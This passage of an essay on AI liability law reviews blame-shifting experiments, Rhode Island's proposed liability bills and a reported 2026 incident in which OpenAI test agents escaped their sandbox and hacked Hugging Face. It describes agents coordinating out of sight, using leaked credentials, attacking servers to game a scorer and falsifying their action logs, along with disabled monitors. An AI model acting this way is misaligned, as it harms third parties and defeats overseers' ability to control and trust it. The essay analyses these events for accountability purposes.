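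Carro and Lagnado's results also count against the crumple zone, because Henry received less than half as much blame as the developer when he had asked only for money. The mock jury results give it some support, since users' share of the fault rose in 48 of the 97 answers by the stricter measure. Differences in method may explain much of this contrast. People who read about Henry learned exactly what the developer had done wrong and could blame each party separately, while the jurors had to assign the AI's share of the fault to someone. Henry was also an ordinary customer, whereas Elish is mainly concerned with operators whose job is to watch the machine, and people may expect more of those operators.

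### Cheating through a machine

Carro and Lagnado's participants judged Henry far more leniently for a vague request than for an explicit order. People who want to profit from wrongdoing may exploit that leniency by keeping their instructions vague. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), using a game in which people earned one cent for each point on a die and could report a higher roll than they had seen.

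In the first study, 597 Americans either reported ten die rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple program. Those who used the program either specified which number it should report for each roll, picked a set of example reports for it to learn from, or turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who set explicit rules, 50% of those who picked examples and 15% of those who used the dial. A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results.

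Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they do not have to state the dishonest act, because they can then deny that they meant it. The dial may explain part of the fall in honesty, since only one of its seven settings counted as honest and someone choosing at random would have picked it about 14% of the time. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the study does not show that people felt less guilty about the extra cheating they requested.

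In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI. They asked the AI to cheat no more often than they asked the human to. In a tax game, the difference was small, with people telling the AI to declare 83% of their income on average and the human 85%. Having a machine to blame does not seem to make people much more dishonest if they still have to say what they want. The AI models were much more likely than the humans to carry out instructions to cheat fully, doing so about 60% to 95% of the time, compared with about 25% to 40% for humans. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so those figures are weak evidence about current ones.

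Nobody in these games assigned blame to anyone else. Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian studied how people do so in 2024, and found that people attributed moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. This suggests that a company's managers may sincerely believe an excuse that an outsider would reject. Juries and most regulators are outsiders, which may be why the excuse is less accepted in public than inside the company.

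### Outside the laboratory

Carro and Lagnado's story opens with "Investigations confirmed", and readers learn as fact that the AI chose the crime and the developer neglected its tests. In a real lawsuit, the two sides would dispute both claims. The company might bring experts to testify that its tests met the industry's standards, and the victim would need money to hire her own experts. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors each worked alone for a median of 48 minutes, whereas real jurors hear evidence for days and must agree on a verdict together.

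Many disputes never reach a jury. A plaintiff sued Microsoft in Maryland in 2023 over its chatbot Bing, and in October 2024 the court paused the case pending private arbitration. Regulators look at whether a company broke a rule rather than how to divide the blame, and a company with money can influence how that rule is written. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers cannot measure that influence.

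The effect of a defendant's wealth is uncertain even in front of a jury. Nguyen and colleagues did not tell their jurors which party could afford to pay, because American courts generally treat this as irrelevant to fault. They cite research by Hans, who found little support for the idea that jurors rule against corporations simply for being rich. Jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, but they were also more suspicious of people who claimed to have been injured. These attitudes could partly cancel out when someone sues over harm caused by a chatbot.

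Jurors may also adjust their findings of fact when they know how a verdict will affect payment. In the last stage of their experiment, Nguyen and colleagues taught some jurors rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on payment, such as one that denies any compensation to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. Only 10 of 258 answers then crossed the relevant threshold. One juror gave the same reasons but lowered the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, which allowed the victim to be paid.

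The most direct test of the liability shield would keep the developer's conduct the same and change only how the story describes the machine. Half of the readers would learn that the agent "chose to lie" about the pump's safety test, and the other half that the software had produced a false report. Neither of the 2026 experiments made this comparison. Even if both groups blamed the developer equally, the result would hold only for people who already knew what the developer had done. Readers gave the developer in Carro and Lagnado's story 82 points of blame because they had read that it skimped on security tests. A real victim would first have to obtain the test records to learn this.

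## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Victims usually have to fight for a developer's test records, but OpenAI published a long account of the attack the next month. The published material includes what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another during the attack, and what OpenAI's staff had noticed beforehand. In this account, the agents seem to have known they were breaking the rules, although no person had told them to.

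### What happened in July

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with fewer safeguards than the models the company sells so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they left their test environment and broke into other organizations' systems.

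Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

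The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and passwords. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, but the company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company's later investigation found that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets, which seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. The agents also used four accounts on other online services, and between 13 and 19 July they broke into part of OpenAI's own research network.

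Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July about suspicious activity in their network, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The programmer Willison (2026), citing a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July.

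### What OpenAI had already seen

The agents' behaviour had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was training its research models.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for others in an internal software service | |
| Late May | Some reached the internet without permission | A team noticed this, and the messages |
| 26 June | Some gained administrator access to the service | |
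| 4–5 July | Their heavy use crashed the service | Security staff opened an incident, blocked one route and removed exposed passwords |
| 8 July | They set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Staff had rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | They attacked Hugging Face | |

The leaders who dealt with the crash did not know how significant the messages were, though another team had been watching them in May. OpenAI had also built monitors that read a model's written reasoning and raise an alarm, but did not run them on these tests. It later found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when given the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT's customers.

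OpenAI had a reason to switch off some protections, since a test of attacking software can't show what a model can do if the model refuses to attack. But this doesn't explain the missing monitors, because monitoring an agent doesn't change its abilities. OpenAI accepted that it should have reacted sooner to some of the early signals and wrote that the incident "should never have occurred".

OpenAI could not have predicted that its agents would attack Hugging Face on 11 July, but some of its staff knew in May that agents were getting onto the internet against the rules. OpenAI is therefore in a much weaker position to deny responsibility than Matthias's elevator company, which could not have known what its machine would do.

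### The word "rogue"

Journalists soon called the agents rogue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) used the phrase "the rogue AI incident", and a panel for congressional staff and others in Washington was titled "AI Rogue Agents: Who's Liable When They Act on Their Own?"

Bernard Montel, an executive at the security company Tenable, argued in an interview for TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026) that these models have no agency or malice and merely pursue the objectives people set for them, sometimes by a shortcut the developer failed to anticipate. He said that calling a software failure a rebellion gives the company a scapegoat and distracts regulators from enforcing liability. The Indian Express summarizes a more careful point from the Cambridge researcher Eryk Salvaggio, that words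 such as "rogue", "deceptive" and "scheming" can carry assumptions about intention that the behaviour itself may not establish.

TechRadar's article says that in many of these cases the companies themselves used the label, but OpenAI relied on other words in its two main accounts of this attack. In July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". In August, it called their actions "misaligned" with the goals of their tasks. Calling the actions misaligned is functional attribution, because it compares what the agents did with what OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI also warned in August that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That could be the start of an excuse, but OpenAI goes on to list its own mistakes in the same document.

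OpenAI's accusers also found the word "rogue" useful. In September a public interest law group sued the company. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarizes the claim as a failure to control hundreds of rogue agents that OpenAI knew were "running amok". People who sue over a dog bite argue in the same way when they say the owner knew the dog was vicious, since the worse the dog's temper, the stronger the case against an owner who let it out.

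So "rogue" excuses a developer only if the listener makes the exclusion assumption, and Montel is right that some listeners will. But his own language could also shield developers. He says that an AI agent is an automated tool and that accountability always lies with the people who configured its permissions. If a hospital bought an agent that did harm, the agent's developer could use that claim to blame the hospital technician who configured its permissions.

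### Was it agency laundering?

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call the kind of conduct suspected in Montel's complaint "agency laundering". In a 2019 article, they define it as obscuring one's moral responsibility by having a technology or process take some action, and letting it keep others from demanding an account when the results are bad. One of their examples concerns programs that evaluate schoolteachers. A school district might dismiss a teacher and answer her questions by pointing to her score. The district could explain the dismissal, since it chose the program and decided how much the score would count, but she never gets an explanation.

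Agency laundering differs from a responsibility gap because somebody is responsible and is hiding it. It is one way to create a liability shield, and it doesn't require anyone to think that the technology has intentions. The school district would more likely call the program objective than say that it made a choice.

Calling the agents "rogue" would have laundered OpenAI's agency only if the word had hidden the company's part in the attack and stopped people from asking about it. OpenAI's July account comes closest to doing this. It described the test environment as "highly isolated" and the incident as unprecedented, and did not mention that staff had seen agents on the internet in May. OpenAI's security team may not have known, because the investigation was only days old. The company published the warning signs itself five weeks later. The word "rogue" did not stop people from asking questions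 either, and by the autumn regulators, a senator and several state attorneys general were demanding answers.

The terms of the outside investigation did more to direct attention to the agents. Wijk and colleagues had access to raw transcripts, took no payment from OpenAI and reported that, apart from what they noted, it had withheld nothing important to their conclusions. But their agreement covered only what the agents did and why. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how well OpenAI had responded. The public therefore has independent evidence about what the agents were thinking, but relies mostly on OpenAI's account of what its managers did. That account was quite damaging to the company, so this doesn't look like a cover-up. But a less candid developer could use the same terms to publish an honest outside report that never examined the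 developer's own conduct.

Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, describes a broader pattern that she calls "responsibility laundering". She told The Indian Express that when a harm is spectacular, companies present the system as autonomous and surprising and themselves as worried stewards. When a harm is mundane, they present the system as a mere tool that an operator misused. OpenAI used part of the first description when it called the attack a "warning shot" for the whole world, and again when its spokesman said that California was singling it out over a challenge facing other major laboratories. Other companies have had similar incidents, but that does not explain why OpenAI left its monitors off. OpenAI could not use the second description because it had built and run the agents itself and was responsible for checking them, so it had no customer to blame.

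### What the agents were after

Early accounts suggested that the agent meant no harm. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who had helped reconstruct the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read in August support only part of this. The agents were trying to pass a test, but they realized that the attack was out of scope and unethical. One agent wrote that using a leaked password against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on because of the goal. Another stopped because it thought the intrusion would do real harm, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack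 quickly joined in.

Within a few hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers without using the flaws they were supposed to use. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved as intended, so cheating was the only way to pass. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper, which led them to believe that the scorer would check how they had found each answer. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this was the most common reason for joining the attack, and that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an answer had been found, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

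A burglar's motive usually comes from his own life, such as his debts. Almost every part of the agents' motive matches something OpenAI had set up or left undone:

| The agents' behaviour | What OpenAI had done |
|---|---|
| They looked for ways to cheat | It used a test in which none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the message board |
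| They tampered with the systems around the task | In training, it had unintentionally reinforced similar cheating |
| They kept trying for days | It had given some agents enough computing budget to run that long, and had not taught them well enough to stop safely when a task was impossible |
| They helped agents working on other tasks | It had trained models to work in teams, and believes the unauthorized contact grew out of that training |

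In this case, attributing a motive produced evidence against the developer. If the investigators had written only that the software made unauthorized connections, the obvious remedy would have been to block those connections. By asking what the agents wanted, they found that the agents would probably look for another way out as long as they faced impossible tasks and expected a reward for appearing to solve them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had asked for investigations to establish which "motives" lay behind an AI's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The outside investigators at OpenAI could establish only the motives.

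OpenAI can also use the agents' reasoning in its defence. The instructions told each agent to use only one specified flaw, and the agents discussed this rule at length while they looked for ways around it, so the company can say that it had forbidden what they did. A delivery firm could say the same if its handbook banned speeding but it paid bonuses only to drivers who sped. The ban would count for something, but a jury would also want to know about the bonuses.

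The evidence about motives has weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have made that agent's reasoning look better than it was. They could not rule out that it had lied to them. The link to training rests on OpenAI's own analysis, but a company has little reason to invent evidence that it had reinforced cheating.

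### A crime that no person intended

If an employee had done what the agents did, prosecutors would have had a straightforward case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. The agents used stolen credentials, discussed whether they had permission and went ahead anyway. But prosecutors cannot charge a program, so they would need to show that a person or company had the required intent.

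American courts can convict companies, usually by attributing to them what their employees did and intended on the job. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that an employee intended the break-in, but prosecutors could ask a court to attribute the agents' intentions to the company instead. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who supports strict liability for AI developers, points out that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken in, but that the law currently treats an agent very differently. In the same article, Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah doubts that courts are ready to find intent in anything that isn't human.

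The remaining question is what OpenAI's own staff knew. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the newspaper that the company or an individual would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and building or prompting the system anyway. Under the Model Penal Code, that is closer to knowledge than to recklessness. The hacking law requires more than recklessness in any case, since it punishes reckless damage only when the access was intentional. Staff who saw agents on the internet in May could have known there was a risk of an attack, but they were hardly certain that one would follow.

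The knowledge was also divided, since one team had seen the messages and other people restarted the tests. In a 1987 case about a bank, an American appeals court let the jury combine what different employees knew. But this approach works less well for intentions, because a company doesn't form a plan to break into a computer when one employee knows about a danger and another restarts a test.

This difficulty would not have arisen if somebody at OpenAI had ordered the attack. A person who uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it themselves. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers how this rule would apply when an AI agent hires people through online job platforms and they unknowingly carry out parts of a crime. He finds a responsibility gap when a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to achieve it, because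 the hired people don't know about the crime, the user did not want it, and the agent has no legal capacity for guilt.

Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor had called such cases "hard AI crimes" in a 2024 article. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts, so that nobody, human or machine, can fairly be punished. They suggest trying to deter the machine directly instead of assigning blame. An AI agent that weighs the pros and cons of its actions could avoid the crime because of the penalty, even if it cannot deserve one.

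The Hugging Face attack gives a reason to doubt this. The agents believed the scorer would fail them for cheating, which is the kind of penalty Nerantzi and Sartor have in mind, and many of them responded by trying to hide the cheating. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although all the falsified entries they found were small tests. Deterrence may still work if an agent is nearly certain to be caught, but that requires someone to build and run the monitors, which in this case was OpenAI's job.

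The attack was also not a hard AI crime in their sense, because OpenAI had not made its best efforts. A criminal court would probably have nobody to convict, yet there is plenty to blame the company for. Human Rights Watch found a similar problem with a careless commander.

Krook would close the responsibility gap by making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and guilty of a crime of intent if they knowingly bypass an AI's safety measures. Developers would face corporate governance duties and strict liability offences for harm to the public. He rejects punishing the agents themselves because he considers it impractical. His proposal for developers would have applied to OpenAI regardless of what its staff knew. It would also allow a court to convict a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution, which is hard to defend if a conviction should mean that the company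 did something wrong. An offence of recklessly running a system that breaks into computers would avoid that problem, though prosecutors would have to prove that someone had consciously ignored the risk.

After July 2026, it would be easier to prove that somebody should have anticipated such an incident. Calo said that OpenAI could point to the lack of any precedent but later defendants could not, and that the proof "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". His point mostly concerns negligence. The present hacking law would be no easier to use, because a company can foresee a break-in without intending it.

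### Inquiries and lawsuits

Hugging Face did not sue, though others did. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but that his company would not take legal action at that time.

LASST, an AI safety group, filed its suit in a California court on 29 September. It argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the suit meritless. California's ban on blaming the AI should keep OpenAI from arguing simply that the agents acted on their own.

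The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information on security incidents, safeguards and marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can investigate whether a company misled its customers about safety without deciding whether an agent misled anyone. Aaron Rieke, a former Commission official, told the Washington panel, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). Participants also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

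Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, and a coalition that included Pennsylvania's attorney general also demanded answers. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says that the company "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI never released it, which matters because consumer law is easiest to apply to products that people can buy.

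California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the most detailed case on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes him as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that the company chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. Under the competition law, the state generally doesn't have to prove that a business intended to break the law. The complaint therefore focuses on how OpenAI tested its models and relies little on what the agents intended.

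The complaint says OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. These include incidents involving Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation. NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cautions that the figure comes from the attorney general and does not mean 80 confirmed attacks on other organizations. OpenAI responded that it had investigated the July attack, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. California has not proved its allegations in court.

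The civil penalties may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If the court instead counted each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, the total would be $3.5 million. California also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from any unlawful conduct, and it is asking for a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models. The order would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

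Calo's prediction about later incidents may already apply to OpenAI. According to the complaint, on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security, another agent left its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. In its August account, OpenAI had written that it expected staff to respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity within 30 minutes, unless they could show that the alarm was false. If this alert was that severe, California can use OpenAI's own standard to argue that the company was careless.

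## Rhode Island's bill that presumes the AI's state of mind and charges the developer

California's case against OpenAI rests on how the company ran its tests. Rhode Island legislators have twice proposed a law under which a developer could be liable even if it had run its tests perfectly. A court would ask whether the AI's conduct would have been a tort, or civil wrong, if a human had done it. If so, and if nobody who used or modified the system was at fault, the developer would have to pay the victim.

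Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored the first version of the bill with people in mind who are harmed by an AI system in a way its user never intended. According to What's Up Newp, a local news site, such victims are unlikely to have a claim against the user and have difficulty proving that the developer was negligent.

Neither version became law. The first stalled in February 2025, when a House committee recommended holding it for further study (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025), and the Senate's copy died that June (BillTrack50, *RI S0358*, 2025). Castro's *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (2026) lists the second version among the bills that failed in the 2026 session. A similar New York bill, the *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (New York State Assembly, 2025), went to a committee again in January 2026, and BillTrack50's *NY A08833*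 (2025) lists no later step.

### What the victim would have to show

The first version, H 5224, is the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). The second, H 8052, is the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). Under both, the victim has to show three things:

- The AI system caused the injury.
- Its conduct would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done the same.
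- The user was not to blame for that conduct, and neither was any intermediary that modified the system, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model on additional data.

The developer then has to pay "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". Neither version covers defamation.

The second requirement is a problem for torts that have a mental element. Fraud, for example, generally requires that whoever made a false statement knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. Both versions solve this with a presumption. If the jury finds that a person who did similar things in similar circumstances would probably have had the required state of mind, it must presume that the AI had it too, unless the developer's evidence persuades it otherwise. The developer cannot argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

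The bill's presumption is as-if attribution in almost pure form. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who compared OpenAI's agents to employees, helped design the Senate's copy of the bill's first version. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he says that many people doubt whether AI systems have mental states at all, so the presumption lets a jury draw the same inference about an AI as it would about a human.

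The presumption applies only to torts, even though the second requirement also mentions crimes. If an AI agent broke into someone's servers, the owner would therefore do better to sue for the tort of interfering with her property than to rely on the hacking laws, which would require her to prove the agent's intent.

### An agent that steals

Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. Suppose one victim is a nurse in Warwick, Rhode Island, who enters her password on a fake bank page and loses $18,000.

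She can meet the first requirement by showing that the agent's emails caused her loss. The second is also easy to meet. A person who impersonated a bank, took the money and deleted the evidence would have known that the emails were false, so the jury presumes that the agent knew it too. The victim meets the third requirement because the user had asked for a lawful business and checked the agent's work with reasonable care, and nobody had modified the agent.

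The developer could try to disprove the presumption, perhaps by arguing from the agent's records that it had confused two mailing lists and meant to write to its user's own customers, but that would be hard to reconcile with the deleted evidence. The bill also offers two defences, but neither would apply. The first requires the agent to have been as careful as the law requires a human in the same job to be, and a human manager who stole passwords would not meet that standard. The second covers only shortfalls in performance, not theft. The developer would have to pay the nurse $18,000, even if it had tested the agent as carefully as anyone could.

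Without the bill, she would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft. Weil says this may be impossible. Even if she could prove it, she might lose, because American negligence law rarely compensates people who lose only money, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and begins to talk intelligently about the markets. A listener who buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money cannot sue the trader for letting it escape, however foreseeable the loss was. Negligence law treats a careless developer whose agent commits fraud the same way.

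Negligence law would probably not compensate the nurse for her financial loss, but the presumption turns her case into one of fraud, for which the law does compensate people. The bill's 2025 version might not have helped her, because it covered only injuries that satisfy the "actual harm element" of a negligence claim, and a developer would argue that lost savings do not. The 2026 version omits this phrase.

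TechNet (2026), in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee, asked legislators to remove the presumption because AI systems "do not possess intent, knowledge, or purpose" and merely generate outputs from statistical patterns. It called the presumption an unworkable legal fiction that would make intentional torts much easier to prove. The objection is weak in the nurse's case, where no one knew about the emails and her fraud claim would fail without the presumption. A court that looked for the programmer's knowledge, as the Singapore judges did, would find none.

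Comparing an AI with a human can mislead a jury about some false statements. A salesman who tells a buyer that a used car has never been in an accident, without knowing its history, is probably lying or does not care about the truth. A language model may write the same sentence because such models sometimes make up details. The jury would presume that the model had the salesman's state of mind unless the developer persuaded it otherwise. This burden seems fair because the developer can examine the model and the buyer cannot. If the developer succeeded, the buyer could still argue that a person who gave such an assurance without checking would have been negligent.

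### How the versions differ

The New York bill closely follows Rhode Island's 2025 version, but the 2026 version differs from both.

| | Rhode Island, 2025 | Rhode Island, 2026 | New York, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and versions of them | Any AI system | Models above the same threshold |
| Developer | Whoever trained the model or did very extensive fine-tuning | Whoever trained or fine-tuned the system | Whoever first trained the model |
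| Who can claim | People who were not using the model | Anyone who was injured | People who were not using the model |
| The user or intermediary is to blame if they | Intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | Intended the conduct or caused it through negligence | Intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it |
| The two defences apply to | Strict liability | All liability | Strict liability |

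The first change brings small companies under the law. In 2025, business groups cited a start-up by two Brown University students that uses AI for medical billing, though the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) conceded that it fell below the bill's threshold. The 2026 version has no threshold, so the students could be liable as developers if they had fine-tuned a model. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) used the example again but still described the bill as covering certain models and harm to non-users, which was no longer accurate.

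The rule about users also affects whether the nurse could recover. Suppose the user in the nurse's case had read that such agents sometimes commit fraud and checked its emails every day, but the agent still fooled him. Under the 2025 version, the developer would escape strict liability because the user could have anticipated the fraud, and the user would not have to pay because he took reasonable care. The bill was meant to close this kind of gap, which would grow as more users learned from incidents like the attack on Hugging Face what agents might do. Under the 2026 version, the nurse could recover from the developer because the user was not negligent.

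All three versions release the developer from strict liability entirely if the user is at fault, even when the user cannot afford to pay. A developer would therefore have a good reason to argue that the user should have watched the agent more closely. The rule also works oddly when a developer tests its own system, because its staff are the users. OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not cover the attack because its staff were negligent, but it would have had to admit that negligence.

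### The defence that goes further than the claim

The second defence in both Rhode Island versions covers what the legislators called a "capabilities failure". The model performs worse than its user intended or reasonably expected, but in a way that would not be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human had done it. The 2025 version made both defences "affirmative" defences to strict liability, so the developer would have to raise and prove them. They added little, because a victim already has to show that the AI's conduct would be a wrong if a human had done it.

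The 2026 version made each of them "an absolute defense to liability, including liability under the common law or existing statutes". Read literally, this blocks claims that people can already bring.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that finds 95 of every 100 tumours, because good radiologists find only 80. The developer learns that the program often misses tumours in images from one make of scanner, but does not send out a simple correction. The program then misses a patient's tumour that a careful radiologist would also have missed. Without the bill, the patient could sue the developer for negligence, because it knew about the fault and could easily have fixed it. The 2026 version would leave her worse off, because the developer could end her claim by replying that a human who missed this tumour would have done nothing wrong.

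The other defence has the same effect. Ramakrishnan, criticizing vicarious liability for AI in general, imagines someone who asks a model whether a mushroom is edible, eats it and falls ill. If the model made up its answer, it was careless by human standards. If it took the answer from a database that the developer had attached, it may have been entitled to trust the database, even if the developer had compiled it carelessly. Ramakrishnan thinks it absurd that the model's care should excuse the developer, as it would under the 2026 version of the bill.

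The comparison with a human therefore helps the nurse, because a person who did what the agent did would be a thief. The patient's claim fails under the same comparison, since a person would not be at fault for doing what the program did. Developers would also gain more protection as AI systems improve. When a program does a job much better than people can, most of its failures will be ones that even a careful person would not have avoided, and developers would be immune from liability for all of those.

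The legislators may not have intended this. According to the explanation attached to the bill, it would give people injured by AI a way to sue, with no mention of taking any claims away. The defences also apply to a "covered model", a term that the 2025 version defined and the 2026 version does not, which suggests that somebody didn't finish editing the old text. A judge might therefore decline to apply the defences as written, although somebody did add the words about the common law and existing statutes.

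TechNet, whose members would benefit most, called the defences "narrow" and asked for broader ones. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a model bill in July that avoids the problem. It would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable without displacing claims for negligence or defective products. It would also void contracts that force others to cover those developers' costs.

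### The bouncer who leaves the door

Instead of writing a new rule for developers, legislators could treat an AI system like an employee and hold the company vicariously liable for its wrongs. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, uses a nightclub to show the weakness of this idea. The club is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm by handling him too roughly at the door, but not if the bouncer abandons his post to attack a romantic rival, because he is then no longer doing his job.

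Weil thinks that OpenAI's agents resembled the rough bouncer, because they broke the law to get the high score OpenAI had set them to achieve. If the law treated them as employees, OpenAI would probably be liable. But if an AI instead pursued a goal that it had picked up during training and that its developers had never intended, it would be like the jealous bouncer, and the developer would probably not be liable.

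This would make vicarious liability useless in the cases that worry AI safety researchers most. It would also bring back the exclusion assumption, because the developer would escape liability whenever the AI's purposes were its own. The rule makes sense for the bouncer, who brought his jealousy to work from his private life, but an AI system has no private life. Even a goal nobody wanted it to have came from training that the developer designed and ran. This point is close to Hilbert's argument that the only intentions in such a system are human ones.

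Ramakrishnan raises the same problem with a smaller case. A user asks an agent to buy party supplies, and while browsing the web it defrauds a stranger for reasons unrelated to the party. Courts would have to stretch "scope of employment" a long way to hold anyone vicariously liable. Vicarious liability also would not apply to a developer that had given its model away, because the model would be acting for whoever downloaded it.

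Rhode Island's bill avoids both difficulties because it has no rule about the scope of the job. The developer pays regardless of the AI's goal or who was running it. The bill therefore has courts treat the AI like a person when deciding whether there was a wrong, but not when deciding who pays.

### Should a careful developer pay?

Weil wants the law to treat developing the most advanced AI like blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. In the United States, these activities carry strict liability because they remain dangerous even when people do them carefully. The bill does not go quite that far. A developer pays only if the AI's conduct would be a wrong if a human did it, whereas the owner of a wild animal that bites someone has to pay without any such test.

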